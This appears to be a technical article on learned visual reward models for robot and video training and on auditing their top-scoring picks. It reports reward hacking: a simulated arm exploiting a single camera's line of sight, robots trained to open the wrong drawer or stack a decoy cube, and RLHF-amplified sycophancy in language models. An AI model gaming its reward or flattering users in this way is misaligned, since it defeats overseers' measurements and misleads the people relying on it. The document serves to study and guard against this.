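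RoboReward signalled success 51 times during training, and 45 of those signals were wrong, often because the arm had handled the wrong object. Robometer signalled success 18 times, always correctly. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes on the robot, the success rate had risen from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer. A scorer can evidently improve a policy even when most of its success signals are wrong, perhaps because its grades during each attempt carry some useful information.

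Results were worse on a two-stage task, in which the robot had to put a toy or real ear of corn into a pot and then put the lid on. The initial policy, π0, tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward often graded this 5 out of 5, so the robot moved on to the lid, and training gave the policy no incentive to correct the error. The success rate stayed at 20%, against 70% with Robometer, and the policy trained on RoboReward often dropped the corn into various parts of the dish rack.

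The team that ran this comparison built Robometer, and each success rate comes from 20 trials, so 55% is 11 successes and 85% is 17. The count of false successes is the stronger evidence. Ordinary tests can miss the problem when they use only recordings of successful attempts, which can't show how a scorer treats failures. On such recordings from robots outside its training data, RoboReward's progress estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with elapsed time.

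### Exploiting the camera's line of sight

A single camera makes some failures look like successes. In 2025, students on a Stanford reinforcement learning course trained a simulated arm to reach a red target, using the vision-language model Gemma-3 to score it. Before training, they compared the model's scores with how close the gripper actually was to the target. The correlation was 0.6 when the gripper and target lay in a plane parallel to the screen, but −0.2 when they lay along the camera's line of sight.

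The trained arm exploited this weakness. Across 100 random targets, more than 80% of its final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the line of sight, where the gripper appeared to overlap the target. The gripper was close enough to count as a success in only 7% of attempts. When the students trained with a front view in half of the simulations and a side view in the other half, the success rate rose to 41% and the corridor disappeared. The percentages are rough because this was coursework on one simulated task with few runs, but the pattern is clear. OpenAI saw similar behaviour in 2017, when a simulated hand trained on human feedback hovered between the camera and an object so that the hand appeared to be holding it.

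### When the measure of true quality is also learned

The robot and maze failures are judged against a known ground truth. Most of the video results above use VBench or VBench-2.0, which rely partly on learned models. VBench scores imaging and aesthetic quality with networks trained on human ratings, and detects motion with another trained network. VBench-2.0 combines general-purpose evaluators with specialist metrics, calibrated against human annotations. A drop in these scores is evidence that quality fell, but the benchmarks also miss some flaws.

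In Su and colleagues' fixed-scorer run where imaging quality fell from 67.91 to 60.01, VBench's aesthetic score rose from 60.34 to 64.17. A developer who used the aesthetic score as the ground truth would have reported an improvement. Averaging the measures would also have hidden the damage, because the mean of six VBench scores fell by less than one point.

Human checks of over-optimized video remain rare. For *Diffusion-DRF*, 16 annotators preferred the paper's method to the untuned generator in 29% of comparisons and the untuned generator in 17%, with ties in the rest. Nobody made the same comparison for the PickScore and VideoAlign runs, so the only evidence of their decline comes from VBench-2.0. Li's raters compared original clips with copies in which the team had repeated frames or substituted motion from another video, but they did not judge the over-optimized editor's output.

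The table below lists each symptom with a measurement that can reveal it. These measurements work best when developers keep them out of the training reward, because a generator can learn to exploit them too.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Measurement that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Blur or grid patterns within tens of updates | Latent scorer with no anchor to real footage | Inspection of decoded samples every few updates |
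| Little or no movement | Still-image scorer, or a reward for similarity between frames | Share of videos that move; scores for deliberately frozen copies |
| Generated videos outscore real ones while looking worse | Generator has left the scorer's training data | Average scores of real and generated videos for the same prompts |
| Samples that look alike | Scorer favours a narrow style | Variation among samples, compared with the initial generator |
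| Oversaturated colours or extreme contrast | Scorer for beauty or general preference | Blind human comparison with the initial generator |
| Deformed objects or lettering | Scorer for agreement with the prompt | Human inspection of shapes and text |
| Confident movement to a wrong answer | Scorer responds to smooth, purposeful motion | Programmed check of both the route and the scene |
| Robot stops early or repeats a near miss | False success signals | Human review of attempts that the scorer marked as successes |
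| Gripper lines up with the target without reaching it | Single camera with poor depth information | Second camera, or true distance in a simulator |

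## Testing whether the scorer's top picks can be trusted

Most of the failures described so far were found only after training. To find them earlier, a developer usually starts with a test set of videos or robot recordings that the scorer has not seen, labeled by people or a simulator. The error on a test set is an average over all its examples, but an optimizer acts mostly on the few with the highest scores, so a low average error does not guarantee a low error on those.

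### Evidence that accuracy helps

Lee and colleagues tested in simulation whether more accurate scorers train better policies. They trained a vision-language model to grade robot episodes from 1 to 5, saved it at several stages of training, and added the untrained base model. For each version, they measured the mean absolute error on held-out episodes, which is the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one. They then used each version as the reward for reinforcement learning on three manipulation tasks. Versions with lower error produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

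Their real-robot results suggest the same thing. The benchmark error below comes from 2,831 recordings with human-checked grades, and each success rate from 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Benchmark error | Toy placed on towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Human | – | 75% | 90% |

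The simulated experiment favored accuracy as a measure of the scorer in two ways. First, the scorer versions ranged from untrained to fully trained, so the result doesn't show that test error can distinguish between two good scorers. Second, the policies' behavior could change only in limited ways. Lee's team, like Liang's in the dish-rack experiment, used DSRL, a method that leaves the policy unchanged and trains only the choice of random noise fed into it. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) introduced DSRL in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* and note that a policy trained in the standard way turns any such noise into an action like those in its training data. The optimized policies therefore probably kept producing episodes similar to the held-out ones.

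This restriction isn't enough by itself. In the dish-rack experiment, 45 of RoboReward's 51 success signals were still wrong. An average over many robots can hide failures like these. RoboReward 8B had the lowest overall error of the 22 models Lee's team tested, but its error was 0.10 grades on one robot dataset and 1.39 on another.

Studies of language models differ on how much accuracy helps. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a set of accuracy tests for text reward models, reports a high correlation between its results and the models' performance in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models match individual users' preferences, found rank correlations of only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two other benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

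*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives one reason for such gaps. During training, a reward model scores only the policy's own outputs, which may differ substantially from the pairs in a benchmark. The paper also shows that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy slowly, because scores that barely differ give a weak signal. The same model would be ideal for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores.

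### How an accurate scorer can pick badly

Ma and Zhao prove that a scorer can have a near-perfect R² and still choose the worst candidate in a pool. R² is 1 minus the scorer's total squared error divided by the total squared variation in true quality, so a perfect scorer has an R² of 1. Suppose that half of 1,000 videos have a quality of 1 and the other half have a quality of 0. The scorer rates every video correctly except one with a quality of 0, which it scores at 1.1. The squared error is 1.1² = 1.21 and the squared variation is 250, so R² is about 0.995. The scorer still picks the video it misjudged, and the regret is 1, the full range of quality.

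A scorer can also pick the better video despite a very low R². If two videos have qualities of 0 and 1 and the scorer gives them 0 and 11, R² is −199, but the scorer still ranks the better video first.

Two scorers with the same mean squared error can pick different videos. Suppose one of 100 videos has a quality of 1 and the rest have a quality of 0. A scorer that is off by 0.2 on every video gives the good one at least 0.8 and the others at most 0.2, so it picks the good one. A second scorer is exact on 99 videos but gives one bad video a score of 2, so it picks that video. Both scorers have a mean squared error of 0.04.

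Selection depends on the order of the scores. Ma and Zhao prove that the top pick is within ε of the best candidate in every possible pool exactly when the scorer ranks each candidate strictly above every other that is worse by more than ε. Developers already test preference models on the order of pairs, but accuracy on random pairs is another average. A pool of 100 videos contains 4,950 pairs, so if the scorer gets one pair in 10,000 seriously wrong, that accuracy guarantees only that at most about half of such pools will give a bad top pick.

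*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves a related result for trained policies. A sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed level of error there are data distributions that allow a policy with high regret. Penalties for moving away from the initial policy don't remove the problem.

Suppose one kind of failure makes up 1 in 10,000 test videos and the scorer gives it 1 instead of 0. This adds only 0.0001 to the average error, yet a policy could learn to produce that failure every time. To be sure that the scorer overrates this failure by no more than 0.1, a developer would need an average error below 0.00001. A low enough average error therefore does limit how much the scorer can overrate rare behaviour, but no visual scorer is likely to be that accurate.

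Prediction error is more useful when the developer measures it on both near-optimal and clearly worse designs. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* considers pairs in which one design is near-optimal and the other is worse by at least γ. A surrogate can rank such a pair wrongly only if its prediction is off by at least γ/2 for one of the two designs. The share of wrongly ranked pairs is therefore at most 4/γ² times the sum of the mean squared errors on the two kinds of design. With a gap of 1 and a mean squared error of 0.01 on each kind, at most 8% of pairs are in the wrong order. However, offline datasets contain few near-optimal designs, and the paper identifies this mismatch between the data and near-optimal designs as the main source of error.

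These findings don't contradict the correlation of 0.83. Lee's team measured a tendency across scorers of very different quality, using an optimizer that could not move far. The proofs concern what a given accuracy guarantees in the worst case and don't imply that accurate scorers usually choose badly. Test error is a reasonable way to discard poor scorers, but a low test error doesn't guarantee that a scorer's top picks can be trusted.

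### Auditing the top picks

Suppose a scorer seriously overrates 1% of a generator's videos. A pool of 100 videos then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of containing at least one of them. The top pick will be an overrated video in 63% of pools if those videos get the highest scores, but almost never if they get middling scores. Rating a random sample of videos can't distinguish these cases, because 1% of the videos are overrated in both.

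Ma and Zhao's remedy is a selection-aware audit, which repeats the selection the developer intends to use and measures only its results. For best-of-100 sampling of videos, the audit would work as follows.

1. Fix the scorer, the generator, the source of prompts and the pool size. Decide how far a score may exceed the human rating before a video counts as overrated, for example by one point on a five-point scale.
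2. Draw a prompt, generate 100 videos for it and take the one with the highest score.
3. Have people rate that video without seeing its score. Nobody rates the other 99.
4. Record whether the score exceeds the rating by more than the tolerance.
5. Repeat with a new prompt and a new pool.

The number of audits needed depends on the guarantee the developer wants. If more than 1% of top picks were overrated, the chance of seeing none in n audits would be below 0.99^n, which drops under 5% at n = 299. About 300 clean ratings therefore give 95% confidence that at most 1% of top picks are overrated. To get the same guarantee from random videos, the developer would have to show that at most about 1 video in 10,000 is overrated, which takes about 30,000 clean ratings. In general, auditing top picks reduces the number of ratings needed by a factor equal to the pool size. The developer must still generate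 and score about 30,000 videos, but people rate only 1 in 100 of them.

An audit that allows no overrated videos is strict. A scorer that overrates one top pick in 1,000 easily meets the 1% target, but it has a 26% chance of failing such an audit of 299 videos. A developer can decide in advance to accept one overrated video, which raises the number of ratings to 473. Human raters also make mistakes, and a single harsh rating of a good video would fail the audit if no overrated videos are allowed, so each video may need several raters.

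The 300 ratings show only that the top picks are as good as their scores indicate. A scorer can pass the audit while choosing ordinary videos over excellent ones, as long as it scores the ordinary ones correctly. Certifying that the top pick is close to the best video in its pool takes many more ratings, because the scorer may give a rare excellent video a low score, and people would have to rate many rejected videos to find it. Ma and Zhao's method for this compares the top pick with one fresh candidate in each round, which takes two ratings. They prove that no audit design can need substantially fewer ratings as pools grow.

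| Guarantee for pools of 100, with 95% confidence | What people rate | Minimum ratings |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of top picks overrated | Top picks | 59 |
| At most 1% of top picks overrated | Top picks | 299 |
| At most 1% of top picks overrated | Random videos | About 29,800 |
| At most 10% of top picks well below the pool's best | Top picks and fresh videos | 5,990 |
| At most 1% of top picks well below the pool's best | Top picks and fresh videos | About 59,900 |

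Even a perfect scorer may not qualify for the last two guarantees, because a new video is sometimes better than the best of 100 others, and the audit counts this against the scorer.

Preference models' scores aren't on the rating scale, so Ma and Zhao have a version of the audit for them that certifies a minimum quality instead. The developer draws 120 pools, has people rate the top pick from each, and uses the 12th-lowest rating as a floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of later top picks will fall below it. This guarantee holds even if the scorer is weak, but the floor will be low.

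Noise in the ratings lowers the floor. If a single rating has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the floor drops by about 1.2 points, and up to 25% of top picks may fall below the lowered floor. Averaging nine ratings per video reduces the drop to about 0.4 points.

### How well the audit predicted regret

Ma and Zhao tested these ideas on three tasks where they knew the true quality of every candidate. Two tasks were tuning a gradient-boosting model, with 1,152 possible settings, and a support-vector classifier, with 576. The third was an architecture search over 15,625 small image-recognition networks from a public benchmark. They fitted 432 surrogates, varying the model type, amount of data and random seed. They trained half on representative candidates and half only on candidates of below-median quality, as often happens in offline design.

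For each surrogate, they measured the regret of its top pick from pools of 100 candidates, then tested which diagnostic best predicted that regret. The audit diagnostic was how often a fresh candidate beat the top pick of a separate pool by more than a set tolerance. The table gives the strength of each diagnostic's rank correlation with regret.

| Task and training data | Audit, many rounds | Audit, 120 rounds | Errors on random pairs | R² |
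|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Gradient boosting, below median | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Support-vector classifier, representative | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Support-vector classifier, below median | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Architecture search, representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Architecture search, below median | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

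The audit's near-perfect correlations with many rounds are expected, because with enough rounds it almost measures regret directly. The 120-round column is more relevant to practice, and the audit still beat R² there in all six conditions. R² was a fair guide on the two tuning tasks but a poor one on architecture search. For video, 120 rounds would mean asking raters 120 times whether the top pick is clearly worse than one other video for the same prompt, a kind of comparison preference annotators already make. The results wouldn't certify a scorer, but they could help a developer choose between scorers.

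Surrogates trained with the same recipe could differ greatly in how often their top picks were overrated. On the support-vector task, two linear models with the same recipe and the same kind of training data overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. In pools of 1,000, however, the top pick was overrated 0% of the time with one model and 100% of the time with the other. Some random forests overrated up to a third of random candidates, but their top picks from large pools were almost never overrated. Each trained scorer therefore needs its own audit, even if only the random seed has changed.

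Ma and Zhao also looked for warning signs that need no new measurements. A top score far above every label in the training data identified the dangerous cases almost perfectly for linear models, but this sign and three similar ones were useless for tree-based models. The main comparison included no neural network surrogates, and none of the tasks involved video or human ratings. The audit's mathematics doesn't depend on the type of scorer, but the correlations in the table might be quite different for visual rewards.

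### Why ordinary error bounds fail at the top pick

Conformal prediction is a common way to attach an error bound to any predictor. In a one-sided version, the developer measures how much the scorer overestimates quality on a set of random candidates and finds a margin that covers the overestimate for 80% of them. Subtracting this margin from a new score gives a lower bound on quality, which should hold for about 80% of new random candidates.

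The guarantee holds only on average over all candidates. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that a bound may hold much less often than stated among candidates chosen for high predicted values. Ma and Zhao measured this effect with 120 evaluations per bound. Across 16 combinations of task, model and data, the bound failed for 12% to 23% of random candidates, close to the intended 20%. For the top pick from a pool of 100, the failure rate ranged from 0% to 99%. With the same number of evaluations, the floor from the selection-aware audit failed for 4% to 15% of top picks.

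*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) develops a form of conformal prediction that stays valid after selection, including selection of the highest-scoring candidates. Ma and Zhao recommend it over their own simplest bound when the calibration examples and the new candidates come from the same distribution. But if the calibration examples are random videos, few would score high enough to be the top pick from a pool of 100, so the method may need many ratings to give a tight bound.

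### When training changes the generator

An audit of best-of-N sampling applies only to the generator that produced the pools, so its guarantee no longer holds once training changes that generator. Ma and Zhao show that the rate of overrated top picks can then rise by as much as N times β, where β is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new generators give to any event. For pools of 100, a β of 0.01 allows a rise of 100 percentage points, which makes the guarantee useless.

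Their own guarantees held up better than this bound suggests. When they mixed more and more weak architectures into the pools, the failure rate of an old floor did not pass 20% until β reached about 0.2. A new audit of 120 evaluations then restored a valid floor in all 48 cases. But adding weak candidates is a mild test, because they rarely become the top pick. Training against the scorer makes high-scoring candidates more common, including overrated ones, so it is a harder test.

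Suppose the initial generator makes one kind of overrated video once in a million samples. An audit of 299 pools of 100 has only a 3% chance of including one. A training run that samples three million videos has a 95% chance of producing one even if the generator never changes, and each update that rewards such a video makes another more likely. The audit was correct about best-of-100 sampling, where these videos hardly matter, but it gave no information about the trained policy.

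Developers can repeat the audit during training, but each audit needs a full new set of rated videos. Auditing 20 checkpoints to the 1% standard would take 5,980 rated videos, and each result would cover only best-of-100 sampling from that checkpoint. Ma and Zhao's theory covers choosing among finished policies, as long as the developer compares them on real episodes. They leave open how to certify a training step, where an error that the policy learns from can affect its later decisions.

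## Predicting which failures training will increase

The initial policy's rollouts can show which failures training is likely to increase, although an audit of top picks can't certify a training run. Most of the evidence comes from *CriticHack*, an October 2026 study in which robots handled the wrong object more often even as their success rate rose. The team trained policies against learned visual rewards in simulation, which records the true outcome of every attempt, and made most of its predictions before training.

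### Two tasks with a tempting mistake

In the drawer task, a robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. In the stacking task, the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block, and a decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, sits nearby. An attempt is a wrong-object failure if the robot stacks the decoy instead. All other failures form a third class, and in most of them the robot achieves very little.

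The robots ran diffusion policies, which produce short sequences of movements by removing noise from random numbers. The team trained all 252 million weights of the denoising network with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each run used 5,040 attempts, and the scorer rated each attempt once, at the end. Robometer takes eight frames and returns the probability that the task has succeeded by the last one. The team rescaled RoboReward's 1-to-5 grade to run from 0 to 1.

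As a control, they repeated the training using the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward. They kept the initial policy, optimizer and number of attempts the same, so any difference in outcome comes from the reward. They then tested each trained policy from the same 512 random seeds. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of these attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the change in percentage points.

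| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened in any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| Simulator's record | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

All five Robometer runs raised both outcomes. With the control, wrong-object failures rose by 1.6 points, well within the margin of error of 3.6. Three more runs with each of these two rewards gave the same pattern. Across all eight runs per reward, wrong-object failures were 8.3 points higher with Robometer than with the control, with a margin of error of 3.3.

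The success rate also doesn't show all of the damage, because an attempt that opens both drawers counts as a success. Over the eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but successes in which the robot didn't pull out the upper drawer rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 with the control.

The third reward in the table follows the method that Liang and colleagues recommend for training with Robometer. It gives credit for predicted progress and treats the task as done once the success probability passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, but only 73% of successes did. Robometer's success signals had all been correct in the dish-rack experiment, so their reliability varied between tasks.

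The effect was smaller with a second initial policy, which worked on a different drawer layout and had already had some training against both scorers. Five Robometer runs raised its success by 8.4 points and its wrong-object failures by 3.8, while training on the simulator's record raised success by 13.3 points and left wrong-object failures about level. The team compared attempts from the same seed before and after Robometer training, and found that training mostly turned useless attempts into purposeful ones, some of them aimed at the wrong drawer. Across the five runs, 302 attempts changed from some other failure to a success, and 189 changed from some other failure to a wrong-object failure. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

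The team then ran policies from the first drawer study on a real robot arm, a Franka Research 3, with a cabinet built to match the simulated one. They did no further training. They tested three policies per reward for 40 trials each, and the initial policy for 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
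| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is fairly certain but its size is not. Each Robometer policy made between 9 and 11 of these errors in 40 trials, and each control policy made between 3 and 5. The gains in success are less certain, because 120 trials are too few to clearly distinguish 17.5% from 10.8%.

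### Why the scorer looked accurate

Before training, a developer would probably check whether the scorer separates successes from failures. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 on the first initial policy's attempts.

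Those 512 attempts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Robometer separated successes from the other failures with an AUROC of .914, but from wrong-object failures with only .539, which is barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850.

Wrong-object failures make up only 17% of all failures, so the overall AUROC would still have been about .76 even if Robometer had ranked every one of them above every success.

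In the study of the second initial policy, Robometer tended to score wrong-object failures above successes. Over nearly 21,000 attempts before, during and after training, its AUROC was .813 overall but only .372 between successes and wrong-object failures. Of the 16 attempts with the highest scores, 13 were wrong-object failures. An audit of top picks from large pools would have caught this, but an audit of top picks from small pools might not have.

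Robometer's scores apparently reflect whether an attempt matches the kind of task in the instruction, but not whether it opened the right drawer. The team rescored 3,584 recorded attempts after changing only the instruction. For "pick up the cup", nearly all scores fell close to zero. For "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged .75, while those that had opened the top drawer averaged .60. RoboReward also scored the middle-drawer attempts slightly higher under that instruction. Subtracting each attempt's score under the wrong drawer's instruction from its score under the right one made the ranking worse, with an AUROC of .19.

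Liang's team did train Robometer on mismatched instructions, pairing recordings with instructions from other tasks and teaching the model to score these pairs as showing no progress. But they drew the pairs from a million varied recordings, so many of the instructions probably differed from the recording in scene or action as well as object, and a model can reject such pairs without telling one drawer from another. *CriticHack* recommends adding recordings in which a robot does the right action to another object in the same scene. *Position* (2026), a paper on failure data for robot rewards, gives some support for using failures this way. It reports that showing a general vision-language model videos of failed attempts with frame-by-frame scores improved its accuracy by about 10% on the hardest tasks, tool use and pouring.

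### Working out the prediction

The reweighting formula for a KL penalty multiplies each rollout's probability by e^(r/β). It can be used to estimate the outcome of drawer training by assuming that every attempt gets the average score of its class. Successes averaged .64 and wrong-object failures .61. The average over all attempts was .32, so the other failures averaged about .18.

With 1/β = 2, the calculation is as follows.

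| Outcome | Initial share | Mean score r | e^(2r) | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 3.60 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | .61 | 3.39 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | .18 | 1.43 | 47% | 48% |

Each predicted share is the initial share times e^(2r), divided by the sum of these products (2.08). Successes and wrong-object failures grow by similar factors because their scores are nearly equal and both are far above the average. Both can grow because they replace the initial policy's many lower-scoring attempts.

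The close match in the table depends partly on a well-chosen value of 1/β, which a developer wouldn't know before training. The team's own calculation reweights all 512 attempts individually and sets β so that the average score rises by as much as it did in training. Over the eight Robometer runs, it predicts increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. For another reward, a classifier trained to recognize success, it predicts that success will rise by 33 points, twice the measured gain. The predicted direction of change is therefore much more reliable than the predicted size. Reweighting can only change how often existing behaviours occur, whereas training can also create new ones.

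The same rule has worked for language models. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied answers that agree with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. In best-of-N sampling, a larger N made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The robot experiments extend this to full reinforcement learning.

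Shapira and colleagues also warn that under strong optimization the top scores matter more than the average. *CriticHack* reached strong optimization with a more restricted form of training, which froze the drawer policy and trained only a selector that chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for it. Trained with GRPO and Robometer, the selector settled on the highest-scoring sequences. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. In the other, successes fell from 10 to 4 and wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53.

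This restricted set-up is also a better test of the sizes of the predicted changes, because the selector has only 24 options and the ideal reweighting is easy to compute. The team compared predicted and measured changes in 26 cases, each a drawer run or a stacking run tested with one decoy colour. For wrong-object failures, the rank correlation was .89. Among the drawer runs with Robometer, the later increase in wrong-object failures had a correlation of .80 with the amount by which they had outscored the average, but only .10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

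Training more gently doesn't fix the problem. The team measured the KL distance per decision and the change in each outcome at four points during the five Robometer runs from the second initial policy.

| Training rounds | KL distance (nats) | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

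Stopping early would have reduced both the harm and the benefit. Policies trained on the success classifier moved slightly further from the same initial policy, to 2.45 nats, with no increase in wrong-object failures. The reward determined which behaviours grew, and the distance affected only how much.

### A check before training

The rule leads to a check that needs no training run:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation scenes.
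2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the learned visual reward.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

The team used between 120 and 512 attempts for this check, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can supply the labels, and on a real robot a person can label the attempts by watching the videos. In the initial policy's 120 trials on the Franka arm, Robometer's average score was .59 for wrong-object failures and .10 for all trials, so the check also raises a warning on real footage.

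The fourth step takes some care because the attempts that a failure could replace depend on how the policy behaves. In the drawer task, training could replace almost any attempt with a wrong-object failure, so the right comparison is with all attempts. In the stacking task, the initial policy tended to choose a cube by its position. When the team swapped the two cubes, the robot mostly reached for the same place and so stacked the other cube. Training could strengthen or weaken this preference, but each extra decoy stack replaced a target stack, so the right comparison is with successful stacks.

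Robometer also scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second position. With the near-red decoy, target stacks averaged .55 from the first position and .73 from the second, while decoy stacks averaged .52 and .67. The cube's position affected the score more than which cube it was, so the team predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks when the decoy was in the second position but not when the target was there.

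The team also tried a mixture in which the decoy was always in the second position but was near-red in half of the attempts and blue in the other half. Robometer gave blue stacks in that position a low average score of .17. The initial policy chose between the positions in much the same way for both decoys, so the team pooled the scores and predicted that training would favour the target. Separate calculations for each colour would have predicted that the policy would choose the target less often when the decoy was near-red. After training, the policy chose the target more often with both decoys.

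The table gives the results for the seven studies that used unmodified rewards, each with three to five training runs. The comparison score is the average over all attempts in the drawer task and over target stacks in the stacking task.

| Study | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Predicted to increase? | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | .61 | .32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
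| Drawer, RoboReward | .95 | .79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | .70 | .63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second initial policy, Robometer | .70 | .34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | .67 | .55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position | .52 | .73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red or blue decoy in second position | .45 | .67 | No | 18% → 0% |

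All seven predictions were right, although the team made those for Robometer in the two drawer layouts after training. In the last two rows, comparing the decoy stacks with all attempts would have wrongly predicted an increase in a failure that training eliminated. Most attempts stacked nothing, so the averages over all attempts were only .34 and .30.

The choice of comparison is also the weakest part of the method, because a developer who made it after seeing the results could fit the rule to almost anything. The team avoided this problem in the stacking tests by making its predictions before seeing the results. However, other policies may trade outcomes against each other in ways that are harder to discover than a preference for a position.

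The size of the score gap doesn't predict the size of the increase either. The gap was .29 for Robometer on the first drawer policy and .07 for Robometer's recipe, yet wrong-object failures rose by about 11 points in both cases. The rewards use different scales, and this form of PPO standardizes its advantages, so multiplying all scores by ten would make little difference to training.

### Repairing the reward

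A wrong-object failure gets its high score because an object that the instruction doesn't name has moved. The team removed this source of reward by editing the video. After each attempt, they restored the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, moved only the unnamed objects back to their starting positions, and rendered the frames again. Robometer then scored the new frames with the original instruction. In the edited video of a wrong-object failure, the arm moves but the upper drawer doesn't.

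On the first drawer policy's attempts, re-rendering lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27. Successes still averaged .61, only slightly lower than before. In the stacking placement where training had raised decoy stacks to 69%, re-rendered decoy stacks averaged .01 and target stacks .55. The check therefore predicted no increase in either task, and the training results matched this prediction. Three stacking runs ended with no decoy stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. In the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's record. On the Franka arm, these policies succeeded in 18.3% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%.

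Re-rendering the video could have changed the scores, so the team also tried re-rendering without resetting the objects. The three stacking runs then ended with between 47 and 91 decoy stacks in 128 attempts, and wrong-object failures again became more common in a drawer run. The fix to the reward therefore came from resetting the objects.

A simpler rule gives no reward whenever an unnamed object moves. The team tested this with a 1 mm threshold. In the drawer task, 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes moved another drawer by more than that, so the rule removed the reward for nearly every success. Training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. A looser threshold might have done better, but it would have to separate harmless nudges from real errors in every scene.

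The re-rendered reward also misses some failures. It puts unnamed objects back before scoring, so it can't penalize damage to them. A robot that knocks over a glass on the way to the drawer would lose no reward. The drawer results don't show any extra harm of this kind, since the upper drawer moved about as often as it did after training on the simulator's record, but a cluttered kitchen would be a harder test.

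With labels, developers can correct the reward more directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops an unwanted behaviour from becoming more common. In the drawer example with 1/β = 2, wrong-object failures have an average weight of 3.39 and all other attempts average 1.87, so the penalty is ½ × log(3.39/1.87), or about 0.30. Subtracting it from the scores of all wrong-object failures would keep their share at 14.1% and let successes grow to 33%. However, a detector would have to recognize these failures in all 5,040 training attempts, and Shapira and colleagues point out that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

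A related experiment in *CriticHack* used the success classifier, trained on 384 labelled drawer attempts, including some from policies that had been optimized against learned rewards. Six training runs with this classifier as the only reward raised success by 15.8 points, with no increase in wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score raised success by 15.5 points, so the general-purpose scorer added no measurable benefit for a single task with a few hundred good labels.

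### How far the evidence goes

The full-training results cover two simulated tasks, with two drawer layouts and three cube arrangements, and the real-robot trials cover only the drawer. Each task has one obvious wrong object. The check might work less well where failures don't fall into distinct types or where a policy can fail in dozens of ways.

The prediction also depends on someone naming the failure in advance. The team knew to look for wrong-drawer failures. If the robot had learned to block the camera, those attempts would have gone into the "other" class, whose low average would have hidden them, as the overall AUROC hid the wrong-object failures. Watching the highest-scoring attempts in each class before settling on the labels would reduce this risk.

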